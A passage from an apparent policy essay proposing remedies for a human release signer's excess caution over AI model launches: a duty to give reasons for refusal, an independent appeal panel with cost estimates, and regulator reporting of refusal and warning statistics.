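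The other two remedies address excess caution. A duty to give reasons for refusing would require the signer to state her estimate of the risk, the evidence behind it, and what would change her mind. She should also have to explain why a narrower release would not be acceptable. Suppose releasing a model with a 1.5% risk only to vetted hospitals would bring half the benefit at a tenth of the risk. The expected harm would be $150 million against $1 billion of benefits. The net gain of $850 million is more than the $500 million from a full release, and the 0.15% risk is well under the 1% at which the cautious signer refuses to sign. The duty would work badly if a vague sentence satisfied it, or if managers used her reasons to pressure her into signing.

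An appeal route would let the company challenge a refusal before an independent panel, which would decide within, say, 21 days. A three-week delay would cost about $115 million for the model that brings in $2 billion a year. The panel should hear appeals only about the risk judgment, because a signer must never have to certify a fact she believes is false. If it disagreed with her judgment, it would issue the certificate in its own name and she would not be liable for that judgment. Companies would probably appeal most refusals, and panel members might also fear blame for a disaster more than criticism for a delay. The appeal route would only add a delay if the panel upheld every refusal, and it would effectively remove the signer's veto if the panel overturned nearly all of them.

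A regulator could detect some of these failures by publishing yearly totals of refusals, successful appeals, written warnings and tests beyond the minimum list. It would need to collect the same figures for at least a year before the rule took effect. If warnings then fell by half while incidents stayed level, the most likely explanation would be that staff were putting fewer concerns in writing.
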